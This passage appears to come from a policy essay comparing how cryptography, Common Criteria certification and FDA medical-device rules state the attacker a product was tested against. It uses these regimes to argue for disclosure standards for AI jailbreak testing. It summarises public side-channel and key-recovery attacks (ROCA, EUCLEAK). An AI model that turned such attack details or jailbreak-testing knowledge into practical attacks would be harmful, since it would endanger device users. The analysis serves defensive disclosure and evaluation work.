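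Goldreich's *On Post-Modern Cryptography* (2006) replied to an early version of their critique. He argued that rigour matters more in cryptography than elsewhere because the attacker acts after the designer has finished and tries things the designer didn't expect. Designers should therefore make assumptions only about the attacker's computing power, not their strategy. He also warned that attackers will probably violate any security requirement the designer failed to specify.

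Goldreich is right about strategy, but a claim has to state the attacker's access as well as its computing power. Bleichenbacher's attacker needed little computing power but a million replies from a server. Neither side of the dispute objects to stating access. Koblitz and Menezes list the definition of the attacker, including how it interacts with the system, as one of the four parts of any security proof. They complain that authors choose the wrong attacker or promise too much afterwards.

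### Who enforces the norm

The pressure to state the attacker comes mainly from other cryptographers. Reviewers expect a paper that proposes a scheme to define its security, and Koblitz and Menezes cite a call for conference reviewers to be "very skeptical" of claims of provable confidentiality for encrypted databases. In NIST's competition, an entry that left out its expected strength or its analysis of known attacks would have been incomplete. Anyone could then attack the 82 submissions. A participant posting as Doge Protocol (2022) brought news of the attack on SIKE to NIST's public forum on 30 July 2022, in *Key recovery attack on SIDH*.

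Enforcement continues after a scheme becomes a standard. NIST will formally review FIPS 203 every five years, and sooner if someone finds a mathematical weakness. Large companies can force a change faster. BagheeraAltered reports that from 15 March 2027 Chrome will stop trusting certificate authority keys that use P-256, a common older type, so websites that depend on those keys will need new certificates.

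The law plays a smaller and less direct part. US federal agencies must use an approved method whenever they establish a shared secret key, and the Federal Information Security Management Act allows no waivers. The rule doesn't cover national security systems and is optional for private companies. It doesn't require anyone to publish an attacker model, but agencies get one because NIST asked for it before approving the scheme.

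## How Common Criteria certificates state the attacker resisted

Common Criteria, also published as ISO/IEC 15408, is an international standard for certifying the security of finished products, such as smartcards, operating systems and firewalls. Government agencies from countries including the United States, Germany, France and Japan developed it. Cryptographers mostly rely on each other to find holes in a scheme, but Common Criteria requires a licensed laboratory to attack a product before it can be certified. The laboratory tests whether the product can resist an attacker of a stated strength.

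### Who writes the documents and who can read them

The developer first chooses the target of evaluation, the product or part of a product that the laboratory will examine. The developer then writes a Security Target, which lists the threats the product should counter, the assumptions about where and how people will use it, and the security functions the developer claims it has. Some types of product, such as passport chips and payment terminals, have a Protection Profile, a set of requirements for the whole category. The developer can claim in the Security Target that the product meets this profile.

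The laboratory studies the design, tests the product and tries to break it. A certification body, often a government agency, checks the laboratory's work and issues the certificate.

| Document | Author | What a reader learns about the attacker | Public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protection Profile | Agency, industry group or standards body | Threats and assumptions for a type of product | Yes |
| Security Target | Developer | Threats and assumptions for this product | Yes, sometimes without trade secrets |
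| Evaluation technical report | Laboratory | Attacks tried, their scores and known weaknesses | No |
| Certification report | Certification body | Summary of the result, the scope and the assumptions | Yes |
| Certificate | Certification body | In the EU scheme, the level of attacker resisted | Yes |

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482* (2024) established the EU scheme, EUCC, which doesn't allow developers to assess their own products. Developers may remove proprietary details from the public version of the Security Target, but not the threats and assumptions that readers need to understand the evaluation's scope. An amendment, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* (2025), also requires the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, to publish the Security Target for every certificate. The rule on removing details could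 also apply to AI developers who object that describing the attacker would give away secrets.

### Scoring an attack

Laboratories measure the effort an attack takes as its attack potential. They add up points for five factors, following Common Criteria's evaluation methodology, *CEM:2022* (2022), which is also an ISO standard (ISO/IEC 18045). The points have not changed since at least Common Criteria's *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2007).

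| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Time to find the weakness and carry out the attack | 0 for up to a day, 1 for up to a week, 2 for up to two weeks and 4 for up to a month; then 3 more for each extra month up to four months (13) and 2 more for each extra month up to six (17); 19 for anything longer |
| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, experts in several fields 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public 0, restricted 3, sensitive 7, critical 11 |
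| Window of opportunity | Unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, several bespoke types 9 |

"Restricted" knowledge is what the developer shares with other companies under a non-disclosure agreement, and only a few individuals have "critical" knowledge. An "easy" window means less than a day of access and fewer than ten samples of the product. If the attacker can't get enough access, for example because guards would notice, the attack counts as impossible and gets no score.

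The methodology includes a worked example with a very low score. Users of a computer network choose a PIN of four to six digits, with no repeated digits and no runs such as 7654. Anyone can walk up to a terminal and guess. If the user picks only four digits, the calculation goes as follows:

10 × 9 × 8 × 7 = 5,040 PINs without repeated digits

5,040 − 14 runs = 5,026 allowed PINs

5,026 / 2 = 2,513 guesses on average

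The terminal locks for an hour after six failures but resets its count after five minutes, so a patient attacker can make five guesses every five minutes. At one guess a minute, 2,513 guesses take about 42 hours. That is more than a day and less than a week, so time scores 1 point. The attacker is a layman with public knowledge and standard equipment, and the total is 1. (The methodology calls the access "easy", which by its own table should add another point, but this makes no difference to the result.)

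A harder attack shows how the levels work. Suppose an expert needs three weeks to work out how to read the encryption keys of an office router from its power consumption. The expert uses only public information, needs the router for a few hours, and has a power analysis kit:

4 (time) + 6 (expertise) + 0 (knowledge) + 1 (opportunity) + 4 (equipment) = 15

If the expert then publishes instructions, a proficient technician with the same kit might repeat the attack in an afternoon. The repeat attack would score 0 + 3 + 0 + 1 + 4 = 8, although the router is unchanged.

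The time factor includes the work of finding the weakness and developing the attack. Most counts of attempts in AI tests leave that work out.

### From a score to a pass or a fail

Common Criteria has five levels of vulnerability analysis, AVA_VAN.1 to AVA_VAN.5. A product fails its level if the laboratory finds a working attack whose difficulty score is below that level's threshold.

| Level | Attacker the product must resist | Minimum score of any working attack | Router with the 15-point attack | EUCC label |
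|---|---|---|---|---|
| AVA_VAN.1 | Basic | 10 | Pass | Substantial |
| AVA_VAN.2 | Basic | 10 | Pass | Substantial |
| AVA_VAN.3 | Enhanced-Basic | 14 | Pass | High |
| AVA_VAN.4 | Moderate | 20 | Fail | High |
| AVA_VAN.5 | High | 25 | Fail | High |

The router and the network with the guessable PINs would both fail at every level once the 8-point version of the attack was available.

The label "high" on an EUCC certificate can mislead, because the certificate may cover only AVA_VAN.3, which requires the product to resist an Enhanced-Basic attacker. Common Criteria uses the term "High" only for the attacker at AVA_VAN.5. A buyer who sees just the EUCC label can't tell which of three quite different attackers the laboratory assumed.

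Each AVA_VAN level specifies how thoroughly the laboratory searches for weaknesses, as well as the attacker it assumes. AVA_VAN.1 and AVA_VAN.2 assume the same attacker, but at AVA_VAN.1 the laboratory mainly checks public sources for known weaknesses, and at AVA_VAN.2 it also searches the developer's design documents. From AVA_VAN.3 up, it also examines part of the implementation and reads the research literature. At the top two levels, it must plan a systematic search in advance.

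The scores are less exact than they look. The Common Criteria methodology states that the values "are not mathematically proven" and may need adjusting for different technologies. The evaluator can choose a value between two grades, estimate the effort without carrying out the full attack, and depart from the total if the attack depends on unlikely luck. Weaknesses that are each scored as hard to exploit can also combine into an easier attack. Still, if two laboratories disagree over a score, they can check whether they differ on the time, the expertise or another factor. People who disagree over OpenAI's announcement that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of cyber jailbreak requests could not trace their disagreement in this way.

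A product can pass with weaknesses the laboratory knows about if exploiting them takes a stronger attacker than the level covers. The laboratory lists these in its technical report. Sweden's certification body, FMV, asks only for weaknesses that need an attacker one category above the one tested, which at AVA_VAN.2 means an Enhanced-Basic attacker. Buyers don't see the technical report, and may never hear of these weaknesses unless the certification body mentions them in its public report.

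### Different points for smartcards

Smartcards and similar chips have their own point table, in ENISA's *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025). The December 2025 amendment made this version binding for new EUCC applications. ENISA scores each attack twice and adds the results. The identification score covers developing the attack and showing that it succeeds. The exploitation score covers repeating it on another card, assuming a different attacker has the full instructions. In the general table, publishing the instructions cut the router attack's score from 15 to 8. In the smartcard table, the identification points still count, but ENISA assumes from the start that the attacker will share the method.

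ENISA also replaces the window of opportunity with the number of cards the attacker needs, and sets price bands for equipment. Tools costing up to €10,000 usually count as standard, those up to €200,000 as specialised, and anything more expensive as bespoke. A sixth factor covers "open samples", which are cards with some protections switched off or with secrets the tester already knows. They save the tester time, but a criminal would have to steal them or find an insider, so using them can add up to nine points. AI laboratories face a similar problem when they give testers a model without its filters.

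A smartcard resists High attackers only if every working attack scores at least 31 points. The general table sets the threshold at 25, but it uses a different scale, so the two totals can't be compared directly. The same AVA_VAN.5 label can therefore represent different amounts of attacker effort on a chip and on another type of product.

Except in rare cases, EUCC lets a product claim resistance to the strongest attackers (AVA_VAN.4 and AVA_VAN.5) only if it is a smartcard, is hardware with a protective casing, or belongs to a product type with an approved Protection Profile, because these categories have agreed methods for carrying out and scoring attacks.

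### What a European certificate has to show

Every EUCC certificate must state the AVA_VAN level, and the certification report must repeat it in the summary. If the developer chooses to put the EUCC mark on the product, the mark must also show the level, next to a QR code that leads to the certificate, the report and the validity dates. The 2025 amendment simplified the certificate number on the mark but kept the AVA_VAN level.

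Common Criteria groups its checks into packages called evaluation assurance levels, from EAL1 to EAL7. Developers used to add a plus sign if a product had met any extra requirement, so "EAL4+" could mean that a smartcard had withstood a High attacker, or only that an operating system's developer had a good process for fixing bugs. The European Commission also banned this shorthand, and EUCC certificates must list the extra requirements instead.

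The law can go further and specify the attacker a product should withstand. The introductory text of an EU regulation on digital identity wallets, reproduced by Lexaris, calls for the component that protects a wallet's keys to undergo analysis comparable to AVA_VAN.5. The second version of the proposal for AI likewise sets a minimum attacker.

The certificate doesn't have to list the assumptions, so readers need the certification report or the Security Target to find them. These assumptions can decide the result before anyone counts points. In an example from the Common Criteria methodology, a laboratory can set aside an attack that involves tampering with the device if only authorised people can get near it. The same device might fail if it were used on a shop counter.

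### Windows 2000 and the friendly users

In October 2002 Microsoft obtained a Common Criteria certificate for Windows 2000 at EAL4, with an extra requirement for fixing flaws. EAL4 was the highest level that developers of ordinary commercial software usually attempted. The evaluation followed the Controlled Access Protection Profile, written by the US National Security Agency (NSA). The profile assumed a non-hostile and well-managed community of users, and required protection only against accidental or casual attempts to breach security.

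Jonathan Shapiro, a computer scientist then at Johns Hopkins University, criticised the certificate in his essay *Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation*. He explained that buyers have to read the Protection Profile, which describes what the product is supposed to do, together with the assurance level, which reflects how carefully somebody checked that it does so. High confidence that a product meets weak requirements is of little use. He argued that the assumption of friendly users in practice ruled out connecting the computer to the internet, running email on it or installing software from anyone the owner didn't fully trust, restrictions that hardly any Windows 2000 users followed.

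Shapiro also complained about the cost. He thought Microsoft had spent millions of dollars, largely on documents showing that Windows met an inadequate set of requirements.

Microsoft had not hidden the assumption, and several Unix and Linux systems earned certificates against the same profile. An outsider could read the profile and explain what the certificate was worth, but a customer who saw only "EAL4" learned nothing about the attacker. AI developers could repeat the mistake by publishing a percentage in the launch announcement and the attacker model in an appendix. To prevent this, a rule would have to require at least a short version of the attacker model wherever the percentage appears.

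### ROCA

Certificates for chips from Infineon, a German manufacturer, assumed a strong attacker, but the laboratories missed two flaws that such an attacker could exploit.

Nemec and colleagues, mostly at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic, published the first attack, ROCA, in the 2017 paper *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack*. An RSA key is secure only if nobody can work out the two large prime numbers used to make it. To save time, Infineon's software picked primes with a special structure, which left far fewer possibilities to search. An attacker who had only the public key could recover the private one. This took at most about 97 days on one processor core for a 1,024-bit key. A 2,048-bit key took at most about 141 years on one core, or under two months on 1,000 cores. Estonia had to suspend the certificates on about 760,000 national identity cards.

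The certified chips were built to withstand attackers who could hold, open and measure them, but the ROCA attack could be carried out without touching the card.

The Common Criteria rules may have contributed to the failure. The methodology excludes attacks that depend on a weakness in a cryptographic algorithm from vulnerability analysis, and other parts of the evaluation check that the developer has implemented the algorithm correctly. Keys with badly chosen primes still encrypt and decrypt correctly, so ordinary functional tests would not reveal the problem. A reader who saw only the AVA_VAN level would not have known about this exclusion.

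### EUCLEAK

Roche (2024), in *EUCLEAK*, described the second flaw, which also affected YubiKeys, small devices that people use to log in to websites. Roche works at NinjaLab, a French security company. To prove its identity, a YubiKey signs a message with a private key, d, that should never leave the chip. For each signature the chip also picks a secret random number, k. The signature consists of two numbers, r and s, where s is:

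s = k⁻¹ × (h + r × d) mod N

Here h is a digest of the message and N is a public constant. An attacker who learns k for a single signature can rearrange the formula and calculate the private key:

d = (s × k − h) × r⁻¹ mod N

The time Infineon's software took to compute k⁻¹ varied slightly with the numbers involved, and the differences showed up in the chip's electromagnetic radiation. The software disguised k by first multiplying it by a random number, but that number was only 32 bits long, so an attacker could try every possibility. An attacker had to open the device and record its signals for a few minutes, and the calculations afterwards took Roche about 24 hours. Candid.Technology's *Yubikey security keys found vulnerable to side-channel attacks* puts the cost of the equipment at €11,000.

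The flaw had gone unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 evaluations at AVA_VAN.4 or AVA_VAN.5. ENISA's smartcard table gives a rough idea of how far the attack fell short of the claimed resistance at AVA_VAN.5:

| Factor | Identification | Exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| Time | More than a month: 5 | Less than a day: 3 |
| Expertise | Expert: 5 | Proficient: 2 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public: 0 | Public: 0 |
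| Number of samples | Fewer than ten: 0 | Fewer than ten: 0 |
| Equipment | Specialised: 3 | Specialised: 4 |
| Open samples | Publicly available: 0 | Not applicable |
| Total | 13 | 9 |

The sum is 22, well below the 31 points that AVA_VAN.5 requires. Several entries are debatable. Roche first studied the software on a programmable card with a similar chip, and a certification body might count that card as a restricted sample (2 points). It might also decide that finding the flaw took experts in several fields (7) and more than four months (6), and that repeating the attack takes an expert (4) up to a week (4). With all of these changes, the total would be 30, still below the threshold. The attack therefore seems to lie within the range that the laboratories were supposed to cover, but the earlier evaluations used older versions of the rules, so this score does not establish whether any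 particular certificate was wrong.

Stating the attacker made this failure visible. Otherwise, Infineon could have answered that no login device can withstand someone with laboratory equipment and physical possession of it, but AVA_VAN.5 covers such an attacker. Stating the attacker also helped users judge the danger. Yubico, which makes YubiKeys, said in an advisory reported in Biometric Update's *Side-channel vulnerability found in legacy Yubikey firmware* that an attacker would need the device, detailed knowledge of the account and specialised hardware. Roche advised people to keep using their keys, since phishing is a much more common threat than someone stealing a key and attacking it with an oscilloscope.

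Disclosure did not help find the flaw, and the 80 evaluations included fewer than 80 fresh attempts to break the software. In slides for the talk *EUCLEAK*, Roche (2025) lists 77 certification reports for 18 chips, many of them repeat certifications of the same designs. Laboratories may also reuse results from earlier evaluations. Similarly, 1,000 hours of testing an AI model may include many hours spent on the same few ideas.

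Infineon has since patched the software for its newer chip families, and certification bodies have issued new certificates. Roche's slides list no patched version for the oldest family and no public statement from Infineon as of March 2025.

### Time, cost and the American change of course

High-level evaluations take a lot of skilled work. ENISA expects testing a new smartcard chip at AVA_VAN.5 to take about three person-months, after the laboratory has analysed the design. A product built on a certified chip takes another one to three person-months. Roche calls the process "tedious and extremely time consuming", and notes that the delays leave manufacturers selling technology that looks out of date. A certificate normally lasts up to five years, and a major change to the product requires a new evaluation. This pace would not suit AI developers. OpenAI, for example, released successors to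 GPT-6 Astra within about two months of announcing it.

The National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP), the US certification programme run by the NSA, began moving away from general assurance levels around 2009. It now accepts only products evaluated against a Protection Profile it has approved, and no longer awards an EAL. NIAP wanted evaluations to be achievable, repeatable and testable. Under the old system, two firewalls could both reach EAL4 with different Security Targets and assumptions, and laboratories used their own judgement about what to test. Much of the effort went into paperwork, and evaluations took so long that some products were nearly obsolete by the time they were certified. The newer profiles specify the tests for each type of product.

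In 2014 the countries that accept each other's certificates agreed to recognise evaluations against jointly developed Protection Profiles, and other evaluations only up to EAL2. European countries kept a separate arrangement for higher levels, mainly because of their smartcard industry.

NIAP's approach makes products easier to compare, because every product in a category faces the same threats and tests, but it assumes a weaker attacker. Most of its profiles require only AVA_VAN.1, so a buyer can compare two certified firewalls but learns little about how either would resist an attacker above the Basic level.

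## What medical device makers tell the regulator and what they tell the user

Anyone thinking of buying a certified smartcard can read about the threats to it and the assumptions made about its use in a public Security Target. US rules don't entitle a hospital that buys an infusion pump to anything equivalent. The manufacturer tells the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which reviews many devices before they go on sale, what attacker it planned for. The hospital gets instructions for setting the pump up securely.

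The FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026) sets out what device makers should tell the regulator and what they should tell users. The guidance was issued on 3 February and replaced a version from June 2025. DLA Piper's *FDA issues revised cybersecurity premarket submission guidance* (2026) notes that the agency used a procedure meant for minor changes and technical clarifications, so most of the advice is not new.

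### The attacker in the regulator's file

The FDA recommends that manufacturers include a threat model in the submission they make before selling a device. The threat model should cover the whole system around the device, including the hospital network and the servers that send out updates. It should identify the risks, including those that arise during manufacture, maintenance and disposal, and the measures against them. It should also state any assumptions about the system and where the device will be used.

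As an example of such an assumption, the FDA considers hospital networks "inherently hostile", so manufacturers should assume that an adversary controls the network and can alter, drop and replay packets, the small units in which networks carry data. An attacker who can replay packets might record a genuine command to a pump and send it again an hour later without decrypting it. The example specifies the attacker's access but not their skill, time or number of attempts.

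Manufacturers normally assess safety risks by estimating how often something will go wrong. For attacks, the FDA asks instead how easily someone could exploit a weakness, because it considers past incidents a poor guide to future ones. A manufacturer might reasonably accept a software fault that is a rare nuisance in normal use, but an attacker could learn what triggers the fault and set it off continuously. For the same reason, an AI model's failure rate on ordinary prompts is weak evidence about misuse.

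The submission should also contain test results. Manufacturers should show that each security requirement works and that the measures against the threats in the threat model are effective. They should look for vulnerabilities, for example by feeding the device malformed data and by checking whether several small weaknesses combine into a serious one. Finally, they should provide reports of penetration tests, in which testers try to break in. Each report should state:

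- how independent and how expert the testers were;
- the scope of the test;
- how long it lasted;
- the methods used;
- the results, findings and observations.

These five items are close to the disclosure proposed for AI. The testers' expertise and the duration of testing describe the attacker's effort, and the scope and methods could cover access and adaptation. But a manufacturer could report all five without giving the number of attempts or saying whether the testers had seen the source code. The FDA also wants the original report from any outside testers, not the manufacturer's summary, and an explanation for every finding the manufacturer decided not to fix.

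### Fourteen items for the user

In US law, a device's labelling includes its manual and other material that accompanies it, as well as the sticker on the box. The FDA gives 14 examples of security information that labelling may include:

| Information for the user | What it describes |
|---|---|
| Recommended protections, such as a firewall or anti-malware software | Controls |
| Diagrams for setting up those protections | Controls |
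| Network ports and other interfaces, with their functions and permitted destinations | Configuration |
| The network and other infrastructure the device needs, and how to respond to an incident | Configuration and response |
| A software bill of materials, which lists the device's software components | Possible sources of risk |
| How to obtain genuine updates | Controls |
| How the device reacts to suspicious events | Controls |
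| Features that protect critical functions | Controls |
| Backup and restore procedures | Recovery |
| How an authorised user can keep or recover the device's settings | Recovery |
| Secure settings on delivery, and changes that could increase the risk | Configuration and residual risk |
| Logs and other evidence available after an attack | Controls |
| When security support ends | Residual risk |
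| How to wipe the device before disposal | Controls |

None of the 14 items covers the assumed attacker. The first comes closest, because the protections it describes have to suit the place where people will use the device. If the manual recommends a firewall, a hospital's security team can guess that the manufacturer didn't plan for direct exposure to the internet. The team still can't tell whether the device would withstand an attacker already inside the hospital network, although the manufacturer may have answered that question in its submission to the regulator.

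The list covers less than the FDA's own reasoning would support. Elsewhere in the guidance, the agency says users need to understand which threats a device may face and how well it resists them. It also recommends that manufacturers tell users everything relevant about a risk before leaving them to manage it. A manufacturer that followed this advice fully would have good reason to describe the attacker in the manual, but the FDA doesn't ask it to.

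### What the law requires

The main binding text is section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which appears in the U.S. Code as *Ensuring cybersecurity of devices*. It applies to "cyber devices", which contain software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack. The FDA reads this definition broadly enough to include a device whose only connection is a USB port.

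| Item | Who receives it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Plan for handling vulnerabilities found after sale | FDA | Required for cyber devices |
| Software bill of materials | FDA | Required for cyber devices |
| Security updates | Users | Required for cyber devices |
| Threat model and its assumptions | FDA | Recommended |
| Penetration test reports | FDA | Recommended |
| The 14 labelling items | Users | Recommended |
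| Labelling that is not false or misleading | Users | Required for all devices |

Section 524B also requires manufacturers to have processes that give "reasonable assurance" of security. It doesn't mention threat models or give users a right to learn which attacker the manufacturer assumed. It lets the government add requirements by regulation if they help to demonstrate that a device is secure, and the government might be able to use this power to make threat models compulsory in submissions. It is less clear whether the power would also support a duty to publish the attacker model, since publication informs users but does little to prove security to the regulator.

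The FDA's recommendations are not binding, but they can affect whether the agency clears a device for sale. Under the most common route to market, the manufacturer compares its device with one already on sale. In the FDA's example, alarm software for a nursing station lacks the encryption to counter a recently discovered threat. The agency may ask for more test data and would probably refuse clearance if the data are inadequate. Manufacturers may use other methods to satisfy the law, but Bloomberg Government's *FDA Cyber Guidance Sets Priorities for Medical Device Companies* (2026) advises them to check their practices against the guidance.

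Misbranding rules restrict what manufacturers can tell users. A device is misbranded if its labelling is false or misleading in any way, lacks adequate directions for use, or recommends a use that is dangerous to health. The FDA warns that poor security information could make a device misbranded because its directions are inadequate or the recommended use is dangerous. Advertising a pump as "secure against hackers" after testing it only against outsiders might count as false or misleading. These rules give manufacturers a reason to describe the attacker when they make a security claim, but they can also avoid the problem by making no claim.

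In the EU, binding law covers more of what manufacturers must tell users. The 2017 Medical Device Regulation requires the instructions for use to state any residual risks. If the device contains software, the instructions must also give the minimum requirements for hardware, networks and IT security, including protection against unauthorised access. A European hospital is therefore entitled to know what it has to provide to keep the device secure, but the regulation doesn't expressly entitle it to know which attackers the device can keep out once those measures are in place.

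### The form that hospitals ask for

Hospitals can get more detail from the *Manufacturer Disclosure Statement for Medical Device Security* (MDS2). An industry working group drew up the first version in 2004, and manufacturers provide the completed form on request, according to Lyder in the trade magazine TechNation. NEMA, an association of electrical manufacturers, published the current edition in 2019 as a voluntary standard.

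According to TechNation, the form has 240 questions about 23 types of security capability. Typical questions are whether the device installs software updates automatically and whether the manufacturer notifies customers when it has approved an update. Because manufacturers all answer the same questions, a hospital can compare two products.

A device can have a security feature that fails against a competent attacker. Two manufacturers could both truthfully answer that their devices require a password, even if one had only checked that the login screen worked and the other had paid specialists to spend a month trying to get past it. The FDA would see the difference in the penetration test reports, but a hospital would have to ask each manufacturer for them.

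### Test results with a stated population

Manufacturers of diagnostic tests have to attach more information to their performance figures. Sensitivity is the share of people with a condition whom the test correctly identifies, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the test correctly clears. Both can vary with the people tested, so the figures mean little without a description of the study.

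In the United States, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Labeling for in vitro diagnostic products* (2022) requires the labelling to state accuracy, precision, sensitivity and specificity, where appropriate, and to summarise the data behind them. The figures must come from a comparison with an accepted method, using specimens from both normal and abnormal populations. If the labelling gives a range of expected results, it must identify the populations the manufacturer used to establish that range. This information must appear in one place and in a fixed order, so that readers of different labels know where to look.

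The accuracy of a rapid COVID-19 test can depend on who takes it. *Implementation and Accuracy of BinaxNOW Rapid Antigen COVID-19 Test* reports that Abbott's BinaxNOW test, used at a walk-up site in the United States, detected 87% of infections in people with symptoms but only 71% in people without. The FDA's threshold for emergency authorisation was 80%, which the test met only in people with symptoms.

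The FDA then also tied its authorisations to the number of attempts. *The Impact of Repeating COVID-19 Rapid Antigen Tests on Prevalence Boundary Performance* describes a November 2022 letter in which the agency authorised rapid antigen tests only for repeated use, with at least 48 hours between tests, and told manufacturers to update their labelling. The table below combines these conditions with the sensitivities from the BinaxNOW study. Its last row uses the formula for success within k attempts, with detection in place of a successful attack.

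| | People with symptoms | People without symptoms |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity of one test | 87% | 71% |
| Minimum number of tests if the results are negative | 2 over three days | 3 over five days |
| Chance of at least one positive, if the tests were independent | 1 − 0.13² = 98.3% | 1 − 0.29³ = 97.6% |

The last row is too idealized to print on a label. Someone with very little virus may test negative each time, just as some harmful requests keep failing however often an attacker repeats them. But the 48-hour gap gives the virus time to multiply, which makes later tests more likely to find it. Health care workers carried out the tests in the study, and people at home may be less careful. A manufacturer that wants to claim a sensitivity for repeated use therefore has to measure it.

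A short label that included all the conditions could read: "In people without symptoms, one test by a health care worker detected 71% of infections. If the result is negative, test at least three times over five days."

### Immunity levels with a stated environment

Phones, radios and other electrical equipment can disturb a medical device, so manufacturers also test how strong an electromagnetic field it can withstand. The FDA's *Electromagnetic Compatibility (EMC) of Medical Devices* (2022) recommends that the labelling state the level the device met in each test, the environments it is suitable for, and any departures from the standard test. The labelling should also warn users about sources stronger than those in the tests. The FDA recommends this so that buyers can compare products and choose one that suits the place where they will use it.

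The FDA sorts places by their electromagnetic conditions. It puts ambulances in the same category as homes, even though ambulances carry medical staff, because the two have similar levels of interference. Aircraft, steel mills and the area around an MRI scanner count as special environments, and devices used there need further tests.

One manufacturer's *Guidance and Manufacturer's Declaration* contains the following levels, measured in volts per metre (V/m), for nearby radio signals:

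| Frequency | Level the device withstood |
|---|---|
| 80 MHz to 2.7 GHz, in general | 10 V/m |
| 385 MHz | 27 V/m |
| Eight frequencies from 450 to 2,450 MHz | 28 V/m |
| Six frequencies from 710 to 5,785 MHz | 9 V/m |

One manufacturer tells users to make sure they use the device in the environment described in its declaration. Another manufacturer's *Guidance and manufacturer's declaration* gives a lower general level, 3 V/m, and names professional healthcare as the environment. The lower level doesn't make the second device defective, because the standard behind both tables, IEC 60601-1-2, sets a lower level for hospitals than for homes. RAPS, an association of regulatory specialists, cites FDA advice that interference at home can exceed the hospital test levels in an older edition of the standard.

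A technician can turn these levels into distances. For a transmitter with a power of P watts at a distance of d metres, the standard estimates the field strength E as:

E = 6 × √P / d

A two-watt radio 30 centimetres away produces about 28 V/m, which matches the third row of the table. At frequencies where only the general level applies, the same radio would exceed 10 V/m within 85 centimetres and 3 V/m within 2.8 metres. A hospital could use these distances to decide how far from the bed to keep a radio.

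The FDA also asks manufacturers to submit details that AI developers often leave out. A manufacturer that altered a device to make it pass should describe the changes and state whether the results date from before or after them. It should also test the finished product or explain why results from another version still apply.

Neither a phone that interferes with a monitor nor a virus that a test detects changes in response to what the manufacturer publishes. A result from a stated environment therefore stays useful as long as the environment stays much the same. An attacker can react to a published result, so an AI safety figure needs more conditions and will go out of date sooner.

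### Who uses the information

Hospitals use MDS2 mainly when they buy equipment. Chad Waters of ECRI, an organisation that evaluates medical devices, told TechNation that the form can help with buying a device and installing it securely. Some buyers ask for it in their tender documents. HigherGov's *Solicitation Attachment B* (2025), for example, is an MDS2 worksheet that a government buyer attached to a request for bids. These requests show that some buyers want the information, but not that the answers change what they buy.

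Clinicians sometimes misinterpret accuracy figures. In a survey published in 2014, Manrai and colleagues asked 61 doctors and medical students at a Boston hospital how likely a positive test result was to be right if the disease affects one person in 1,000 and the test gives a false alarm for 5% of healthy people. Of 1,000 people tested, about 50 would get a false alarm and one would have the disease, so a positive result is right about 2% of the time. Only 14 of the 61 answered correctly, and the most common answer was 95%.

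Home tests give users an instruction instead of statistics. In its section on accuracy, the consumer leaflet for Abbott's *BinaxNOW COVID-19 Antigen Self Test* says repeated testing gives more accurate results, and it refers readers who want the performance data to the instructions for healthcare providers. Most home users need to know only that they should test again, but anyone who doubts the claim can look up the data.

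The survey suggests that printing "grade 2, k = 10" beside a percentage in a launch announcement would do little to inform most readers. They would need the limitation in words, such as "tested only against attackers who did not know how the filter works". The technical entry would still help people who compare products or test claims for a living, and they can explain it to others.

### Whether the details help attackers

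Manufacturers can object that a public threat model would help criminals find weaknesses. The FDA accommodates this concern by letting them share some security information only with users, for instance through an online portal, and by not asking them to publish their penetration test reports. Section 524B requires manufacturers to have a plan for coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which people who find a flaw give the manufacturer time to fix it before they publish.

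Information about diagnostic tests is divided in a similar way. The FDA's *Labeling*, a page about tests that laboratories develop themselves, explains that the agency publishes the main labelling document for tests with full premarket approval. This document summarises the required information, while detailed documents such as the test protocol stay confidential. A court later struck down the 2024 rule that the page was written to explain, but the arrangement for approved tests did not depend on that rule.

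The objection that disclosure helps attackers is strong against publishing an unpatched flaw or a working method of attack, but much weaker against publishing the attacker model. Suppose an infusion pump's manual included this sentence: "We tested this pump against an attacker who controls the hospital network, but not against one who can open the case." Most criminals could have guessed that opening the case might be worth trying, but the hospital may have had no other way to learn that it should keep the pump out of unlocked corridors.

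Manufacturers already accept this trade-off in electromagnetic immunity labels. A saboteur who reads 3 V/m on a label learns how strong a signal the manufacturer tested, and therefore what to exceed. The FDA recommends printing the level anyway, because hospitals can't keep strong transmitters away from a device unless they know which ones are too strong.

A summary for users also has to be specific enough to act on. If the pump's manufacturer replaced its sentence with "tested against realistic threats", the vaguer wording would hide no useful secret, and the hospital would not know to lock the door. The same reasoning supports disclosing AI safety claims at two levels, with the public told what attacker a claim assumes and the regulator also told the attacks.

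## Comparing the three regimes, with biometric spoofing tests as a closer case

Cryptographers, certification laboratories and device regulators all expect someone to describe the attacker. They differ in who reads the description and what happens if it turns out to be wrong.

| | Cryptography | Common Criteria | Medical devices (US) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What must be stated | The attacker's goal, the requests they can make and their computing power | Threats, assumptions and the level of attacker resisted | A threat model and test reports for the FDA, and protective measures for users (mostly recommended, not required) |
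| Who reads it | Other cryptographers, standards bodies and engineers | Buyers and certification bodies | FDA reviewers, while hospitals see only the part for users |
| Who checks it | Anyone who wants to attack the scheme | A licensed laboratory, then a certification body | The FDA, before sale |
| What happens when it is wrong | Somebody publishes a break, and the scheme loses its place in a competition or its users | The developer patches the product and seeks a new certificate | The FDA can refuse clearance or treat misleading labelling as misbranding |
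| What prompts an update | A better attack or a scheduled review | A major change to the product, or expiry after up to five years | A vulnerability found after sale, or a new threat that the next device has to counter |

### What carries over to AI

Cryptographers' way of describing an attacker's access would work for AI with few changes. A tester can state how many requests the attacker made, what the system returned, and whether the attacker could use earlier replies to choose later requests. But AI testers can't copy the exact definition of winning used in cryptographic attack games, because a judge has to decide whether a reply was harmful, and judges disagree.

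An engineer can calculate how much weaker AES-GCM gets with more messages, but an AI tester who knows an attack's success rate within 100 attempts still has to measure the rate for 1,000. AI safety claims are also harder for outsiders to check. Castryck and Decru could break SIKE using its published specification and a computer, but anyone who attacks a closed AI model needs an account, which the developer can suspend.

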